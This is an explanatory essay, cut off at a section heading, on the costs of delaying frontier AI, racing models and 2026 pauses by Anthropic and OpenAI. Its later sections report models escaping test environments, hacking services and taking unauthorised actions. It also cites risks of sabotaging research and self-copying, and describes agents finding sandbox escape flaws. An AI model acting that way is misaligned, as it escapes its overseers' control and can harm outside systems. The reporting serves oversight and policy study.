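# Can AI governance make developers and governments bear the cost of delaying unsafe systems?

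## What does it cost to hold back an AI system, and who pays?

Holding back an AI system means training, using or releasing it later than its developer could have, usually to make it safer first. The choice falls mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Governments face a similar choice because they can hurry these companies or make them wait. Waiting may prevent an accident or misuse of the system, but it also has costs, and the people who bear them are often not the ones who benefit from the delay.

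AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. An aligned system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. If the tax is zero, the aligned system performs just as well, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If alignment eliminates all of the performance, the only choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

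The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system aligned. One is to reduce it by finding methods that make capable systems easier to align. The other is to get companies and governments to pay it and not deploy a system until it is aligned. Reducing the tax is mostly a technical problem, while getting anyone to pay what remains is a problem for AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements and institutions that shape what developers do.

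The alignment tax includes the time a developer loses by delaying a system. Developers also have reasons to wait besides alignment. A system that does exactly what its user intends is still dangerous if the user intends a cyberattack, and safeguards against that also take time to build.

### What a delay costs

For a company, the most visible cost is lost revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* put Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, and OpenAI's at $10 billion. But a company can keep selling its existing models while it delays a new one, so a week's delay costs only the additional sales the new model would have brought. That amount is smaller than total weekly sales and much harder to estimate.

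A lost lead may cost more, because it can outlast the delay. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list what a company can gain by going first: patents or secrets that keep its product ahead, customers who find switching inconvenient, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They acknowledge that a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its experience in the market, and that some studies of other industries find that following often pays better than leading.

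The short history of chatbots gives some support to both views, because OpenAI's early lead was valuable but reversible. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, recounts that Anthropic's founders kept Claude from the public because they feared starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway with ChatGPT, and by 2025 its revenue was nearly triple Anthropic's. Yet Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reported 2026 revenue forecasts of $53 billion for Anthropic and $35 billion for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the two firms count sales through cloud partners differently. Nobody can say what Anthropic would have earned by releasing first.

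Staff and hardware cost money whether or not they are building the next model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, another AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is in place. Six weeks of that contract would cost roughly $4.3 billion. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warns in the same filing that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. But a developer that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments, and it can move engineers to safety work. The cost of delay is then the difference in value between the planned use and the new one.

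When AI is delayed, a government loses growth and strategic advantage over other states. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, a six-week pause across the whole American industry would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead if Chinese developers kept their old pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI at all could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but he also calls it reckless to build too fast.

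Finally, the public receives the benefits later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case that this loss is large in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cure most of what kills them. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it, the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If safety is assumed to improve with time, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

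The result depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years of life, the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 33%. Bostrom also counts only people now alive and leaves future generations, for whom extinction would be a far greater loss, to later work. His subject is superintelligence, so the figure of 170,000 deaths a day is a poor measure of what the public loses when a company delays its next commercial model by two months. The public still loses something from such a delay, and developers' accounts don't include that loss.

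### Harm that falls on others

An externality is a cost of an actor's decision that falls on others, so the actor has no financial reason to count it. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a recall of Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. The fault may hurt the driver, who may then sue or buy another make, but it may also hurt a pedestrian who was never a customer. AI can harm very many bystanders, and the harm can be too diffuse to trace to one company or too great for any company or insurer to pay for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk and misinformation among such costs, and finds that in each case the firm keeps a large private gain without bearing the full cost to society.

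A firm that releases a useful model early does not collect everything the model is worth to its users, so in principle a firm could also wait too long. Whether developers wait too little or too much therefore depends on how the benefits of early release to others compare with the harms to others.

### When a developer waits

A developer that looks only to its own interest waits when

**expected private loss avoided by waiting + penalty for not waiting + reward for waiting > cost of delay.**

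The expected private loss avoided is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the part of the damage the developer would bear.

An example with invented round numbers shows how the net cost of delay can differ for a firm and for society. A firm has a finished model and can release it now or spend three months on safeguards. Waiting would cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%. The disaster would do $200 billion of damage, of which the firm would bear $20 billion through lost business and court awards. Waiting would cost the firm $3 billion. Of this, $2 billion is business that would move to rivals, and $1 billion is idle hardware and sales that nobody would make. Users would also go without benefits worth $3 billion.

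| Invented figures | The firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of disaster | 4 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Damage counted | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by waiting | $0.8 billion | $8 billion |
| Cost of delay | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Better choice | Release now | Wait |

The $2 billion that moves to rivals is not a cost to society, because the rivals gain what the firm loses. Before any penalty or reward, waiting leaves society $4 billion better off and the firm $2.2 billion worse off. The example assumes that the rivals' systems are safe. If they have the same flaw, the firm's delay prevents much less harm.

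Each governance instrument changes a particular term in the firm's calculation. Liability raises the share of the damage that the firm must pay. In the example, waiting would be worthwhile only if the firm expected to pay more than $75 billion of the $200 billion in damage. A firm without that much money would be judgment-proof, meaning that the part it cannot pay does not deter it. A fine penalizes the firm for not waiting. It must exceed $2.2 billion if the regulator is certain to impose it, and $4.4 billion if the regulator catches only half of offenders.

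Reputation gives a firm two reasons to delay. Customers who leave after a disaster add to the firm's private loss, and customers, recruits or investors who favour a careful developer reward it for waiting. A rule that also binds rivals lowers the cost of delay, because the firm no longer loses $2 billion of business to them. Its shortfall drops from $2.2 billion to $0.2 billion, which a small fine or a modest gain in reputation would close. But users lose more under such a rule, because no other company is allowed to sell them a newer system during the delay.

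A developer's decision to wait depends as much on its own estimates of the risk as on the money. Suppose the firm wrongly believes that waiting would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Even if it had to pay for the entire $200 billion in harm, it would expect waiting to save it only $1 billion, and it would release the system. Askell and colleagues warn of this kind of error because neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures are hard to predict. Better tests or an outside assessor can therefore change a firm's decision without a change in the law.

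They also warn against taking the profit-seeking firm too literally. They use a purely commercial firm as a worst case, but the people who run and staff AI companies also care about what their products do. In the rule, that concern acts like an additional reward for waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is not implausible.

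In two formal models, firms' private interest in using AI differs from society's interest. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. The firm maximises its profit, π, while society's interest is π − *e·p·L*, where *p* is the chance of a breach, *L* is the loss, and *e* scales the part of the loss that falls on outsiders. The level of deployment that is best for society is never higher than the level the firm chooses. A regulator who controls deployment but not the firm's spending on defence has to rely more on cutting deployment, so a rule that covers only release may need to be stricter than one that also covers security. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) considers an economy in which AI agents divert part of their capacity to other ends. Under its assumptions, a small reduction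 in AI capacity raises human welfare if all firms make it together. Both results are theoretical, and neither shows how long a regulator should delay a particular model.

Waiting does not reduce risk by itself, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of each new step in capability from the danger of living with existing systems. A pause stops the new steps, but exposure to existing systems continues at a rate *w* per month. If safety research achieves nothing during a pause of δ months and the developer then resumes its old path, the pause adds δ × *w* to the total hazard. If safety knowledge grows at a rate *m*, monthly exposure falls during the pause, and the added exposure is *w* × (1 − e^(−*m*δ))/*m*. With an invented *m* of 0.1, a six-month pause adds as much exposure as 4.5 months at the initial rate. The pause is worthwhile only if the new knowledge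 later provides protection that outweighs this added exposure.

The same rule applies to governments, but they weigh different costs. A government counts harm to its own citizens and has less reason to count harm abroad, so an accident that crosses borders is partly an externality for a state too. An agreement that also binds a rival state lowers the strategic cost of waiting, much as a common rule does for companies.

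### Delaying release, training or internal use

A developer can postpone training a model, deploying it internally or deploying it externally, and the costs differ. External deployment is the release of a model to customers. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, in late 2026 Anthropic had postponed some launches and a training run, and planned to try out a short wait before using new models internally to build stronger ones.

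Delaying a release costs a developer sales, but the developer can keep using the model internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal use as "upstream" of release because companies use their best models to write code, run experiments and speed up development of the next generation. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider access, sometimes including the ability to launch training runs. A firm that keeps a product off the market for three months may therefore lose sales during that time and still widen its technical lead.

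The safety gain from a late release is also smaller. A delay protects customers and keeps the model from outsiders who would misuse it, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company before release. Such a model might sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or persuade people to help it, according to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR points out that tests before release come too late to catch any of this. This makes Bostrom's preferred strategy, to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, look riskier. His calculation treats the launch as a single event, a simplification he acknowledges, but a developer that uses a model internally is already taking some of the risk before launch.

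Delaying training avoids a new model's dangers for as long as the delay lasts, because the model does not yet exist, but it also delays everything that follows, including internal research. If the delay instead applies to internal use, the developer has paid for the model and may sell it, but may not yet use it for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. That could be the most expensive kind of delay for a frontier developer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. This kind of delay is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Customers and journalists notice when a product appears, but Kwon and Casper observe that regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company is running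 internally or what it uses them for.

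## Why does competition push developers to release too early?

A developer that waits can lose customers and its technical lead, so each developer may release early even if all would be better off if they all waited. A company can also gain speed by moving engineers and chips from safety work to building stronger models, and its rivals must then do the same or fall behind.

But a developer would also suffer part of the damage from a catastrophe. Whether that is enough to make it careful depends on how much a lead is worth, how dangerous the systems are and how rivals respond. Researchers have built several formal models to try to work this out.

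### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

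A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is Δ ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will therefore overtake whenever *s* × *e* is greater than Δ, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. It can be completely safe if its lead is large enough, but the safety level it can choose falls towards zero as the lead shrinks.

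If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*n* × *e*), capped at 1, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), also capped at 1. In both cases, more teams or more enmity lower safety.

The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, these formulas give no risk if no team knows any team's capability, about 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if every team knows every team's capability. A team that does not know it is behind has no reason to take risks to catch up. With five teams, the risk is at least 60% in all three cases. Halving the enmity would cut the risk among five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

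The teams in this model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. Real developers can speed up or slow down when a rival does, which changes the result about knowledge.

### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) does not fall, and may rise, as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

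Until a disaster happens, a firm earns e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one they call the pacing profile:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race for a while, but then holds back. It pauses if it is above the safety threshold, and moves forward with the threshold once that has caught up.
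- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they start a little above it, they pause until it catches up. If they start too far above it, they race, because waiting would cost too much growth and leave them in danger for too long.

In this pattern, the leader lets its rival catch up because a rival that has drawn level will also slow down, and both firms can then advance without risk.

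Whether firms pace or race depends on the hazard. If two firms are tied at the threshold, each one's discounted profit is 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace and 1/(*r* − (α − β) + *h*) if both race, where *r* is the discount rate and *h* is a single figure for the danger of racing. Pacing is more profitable when *h* is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). Below that value, permanent pacing cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing. Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can last. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can still last, but constant racing cannot, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

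In the middle range, a developer might race even when it would prefer not to. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.9, the leader is at the threshold, and its rival is slightly behind. If both race, the leader's payoff is 0.345. If the leader lets the rival catch up and the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff falls to 0.340. If both pace after the rival catches up, the same formulas give 0.370. So the leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same.

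The threat of future racing can create that expectation. Both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. In the middle range this threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The firm that races first may gain for a while, but it loses the safe growth it would have had if both had kept pacing.

Firms can sustain restraint more easily when they face greater danger. Faster safety research also helps, because a firm then gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. But firms can be stuck in a race even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

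Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. A firm that secretly races during this delay builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which its rival can never close if both then race at full speed. In the middle range of hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, under their condition, the delay can be at most about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 at a constant hazard of 0.6.

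Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with roughly an employee's access. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, however, public knowledge of capabilities can make teams less safe. Unlike those teams, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. That is closer to how AI companies behave, so the case for openness seems stronger. An evaluator could also confirm that a developer is keeping to an agreed speed without making public how capable its models are.

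The version with hidden capabilities also assumes that a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. Internal use carries risks too, so a secret race could do harm before rivals discovered it.

### How strong is each reason to race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure each reason for racing separately. The paper models three identical developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier gives a developer a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all three have at stake.

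Gan assumes that at full speed the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that developers racing at this speed spend half their computing power on capability research.

The model then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe. The required reduction is

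**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.**

*N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The prize makes up a share π of everything the developers have at stake, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the chance of winning it. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25%, because a payoff is worth less if it comes later.
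- Ignoring danger to the others accounts for 0.50%. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, so a delay must reduce the total danger three times as much to seem worthwhile.
- The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5%.

If a common rule set one speed for all three, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because slowing down together would not change anyone's chance of winning.

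Gan assumed that developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ so that the model would match. The 7.5% therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it doesn't measure how AI companies think.

How much the contest matters also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. If Gan removes the contest first, the transition would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. Adding a common rule would lengthen the transition to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%, so the contest explains 91% of the fall from 75% to 6%. But if Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest explains only 39% of the total fall.

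The two causes strengthen each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs a smaller private gain to justify going faster, so the prize influences it more. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be considered, the contest explains 65% of the difference. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan's model therefore gives good reason to think that both causes matter, but not that either percentage holds for the actual industry.

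### People and language models in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. The players also earned points in each round:

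| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had moved furthest won another 100 points, or the players split them if they tied. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

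Suppose player A chooses Safe in the first round and player B chooses Unsafe. A earns 0.6 points and moves one step, while B earns 2.4 points and moves 1.5 steps. If both choose Unsafe in the second round, each earns 2 points and moves another 1.5 steps. A now has 2.6 points and 2.5 steps, and B has 4.4 points and 3 steps. A has taken on some risk but is still half a step behind. If A had chosen Safe again, it would have been a full step behind, with 1.2 points to B's 4.8. Copying an unsafe rival keeps A from falling further behind, but A can catch up only if B slows down.

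Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured before the race, did not predict unsafe choices either.

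The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a participant's choice. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe.

Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this analysis. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only after they accounted for each participant's first choice. Simpler analyses that did not separate rounds by the players' previous choices did not show this association.

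The rules may also explain why it made so little difference whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can win with one unsafe choice, which creates only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. That player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a 90% chance of disaster.

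In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time, and the human participants had chosen it 56% of the time.

The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time regardless of position. Instructions had a much larger effect. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

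It is unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models they compared. Still, the same payoffs led to very different choices, which is a reason not to predict behaviour from payoffs alone.

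### How realistic are the assumptions?

AI may not have a single winner, and OpenAI's early lead proved reversible. In Gan's model, when arriving early helps a developer win half as much, developers cut capability research from 50% to 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. But a race does not need a single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning money and still race when the danger is low.

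Developers are also unequal, contrary to Gan's assumption. A large lead can give a company room to be careful, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but it is not a reliable substitute for rules because the company may not use that room. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, a leader far above the safety threshold races forever because it would have to wait too long for safety research to catch up.

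All three models assume that developers know the danger and agree about it, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about both the danger and the threshold. If one of two firms believes the hazard is low enough to make racing worthwhile, it will race even if the other believes the opposite. The cautious firm must then decide how to respond to a rival that won't stop, so the most optimistic developer may determine how fast everyone moves. Evidence that convinces that developer of the danger also makes it easier for the others to wait.

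The assumption that a disaster ruins every developer seems the least realistic for most releases. It may fit a loss of control over a very powerful AI, but a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers could leave every AI company in business. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they may race if most of the harm falls on outsiders. The experiment with human participants leaves out shared harm, because only a winner can suffer a setback.

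### What would slow the race?

Gan's model can be used to compare several changes under the same assumptions. Its percentages are useful for comparing policies, but not as forecasts.

| Change | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 75% |
| One developer slows down almost completely | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for the others | 57% |
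| Every developer spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| Two developers instead of three | 11% | 53% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

In the model, one company's restraint helps somewhat because its rivals also slow down a little, but it achieves only 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to every company. If all the companies voluntarily promised to keep to the common speed, the promise would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

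A subsidy or rule that increases safety work reduces the danger, but developers partly offset the gain by racing harder. In the table, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research. Gan similarly criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it can make the race less dangerous without slowing it.

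*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, a sufficiently large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes things worse. A government would therefore need to know a lot about the companies before choosing which to subsidise.

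Reducing the number of developers lowers the risk in Gan's model. This result depends partly on the assumption that adding a developer does not increase the industry's total danger if everyone keeps the same research share. If each new developer instead brings its own danger, individual companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers. Mergers would also have other drawbacks, including less competition on price.

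In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately would slow developers as much as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead by doing more research and each developer would bear the full danger its research added. In practice, publication would be much less effective, because companies could delay it or keep some work private. Publication would also give foreign rivals the findings, which the model leaves out.

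Sharing the rewards would also reduce the pressure to race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team that benefits from a rival's success has lower enmity and can take more safety precautions. Companies might do this by owning shares in one another or agreeing to divide future profits.

A common rule on speed has the largest effect of the changes in the table, but it also gives developers the strongest incentive to cheat. A developer that secretly sped up would gain the lead that the others had given up by obeying. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities suggests that inspectors would have to detect this before the lead became large enough to be worth the risk of restarting the race.

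## What have developers given up when they chose to wait?

A company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead and, in Gan's model, removes only part of the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI still did so several times in 2026. They held back models, stopped training runs and moved engineers from new products to security.

Some of these delays followed an incident in which a model escaped from a test environment or entered systems without permission. The companies chose other delays in advance. A pause after an incident is weaker evidence that a company will give something up for safety, because by then continuing could also hurt the company by leading to a second incident, lost customers or stricter laws.

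| Delay in 2026 | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos from the public | February to June | The model's abilities |
| Anthropic moves engineers to security and pauses some training | Staff moves began in April | At least partly, incidents during tests |
| OpenAI pauses some training of models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | An incident and a new model's abilities |
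| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Results of internal tests |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Chosen in advance |
| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of capability research | 14 days for each model | Chosen in advance |

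### Withholding Claude Mythos

Mythos is Anthropic's model with strong cyberattack abilities. In April, Anthropic called it too dangerous for the public, according to the software blog Tech Trenches. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

That estimate is vague, since a significant chunk of several months could mean one month or three, and Amodei made it months later, while defending the company's conduct. The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less in research than in the market, because its own staff could use Mythos in the meantime.

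Outsiders can confirm part of the delay. From April, anyone could see that Anthropic had announced a model but was not selling it to the public. The only evidence for the February start date is Anthropic's own statement.

The delay also improved safety less than its length suggests. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restrictions on its release.

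Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 probably cost it billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

### Pauses after incidents and failed tests

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped its research computers from running frontier models that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

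OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader slowdown over the following weeks. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

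OpenAI paused partly in response to the incident and partly as a precaution. It had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability in its own safety policy.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It did estimate that its ongoing automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If OpenAI monitored all its work and had a fixed supply of computing power, monitoring would take about 17% of that supply. A two-week pause takes up only about 4% of a year. The permanent safeguards may well reduce OpenAI's research more than the pause did, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI monitors only some of its work and the pause stopped only some of its training.

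Anthropic also slowed down after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security conditions before it could return to its previous work. According to a later Fortune article, the engineers began moving in April. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning and suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations.

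By thezvi's account, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 150 engineers were about 3% of the staff and a larger share of the engineers. We can't tell from the company's sales how much the missing features cost. Revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considers slow by Anthropic's standards but attributes to unpopular models, customers' concerns about data retention and strong competition from Astra.

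In its second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The security changes applied to research environments, which Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) distinguishes from the ones customers use.

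During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted training. This is the best evidence that the time was useful, but OpenAI itself judged the repairs sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

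In a November essay, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and a month later thezvi judged it clearly the best model available. Anthropic would presumably have released it anyway, so OpenAI lost only the progress it could have made towards a competing model in those 11 days.

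OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that wanted to wait for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know much sooner.

In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October, after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its permissions. Shelving a finished model wastes more than postponing one, because the developer has already paid to train it and may never sell it. Some of the work can still go into a successor, and by late October thezvi was already waiting for GPT-6.2.

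### Anthropic's postponed training run

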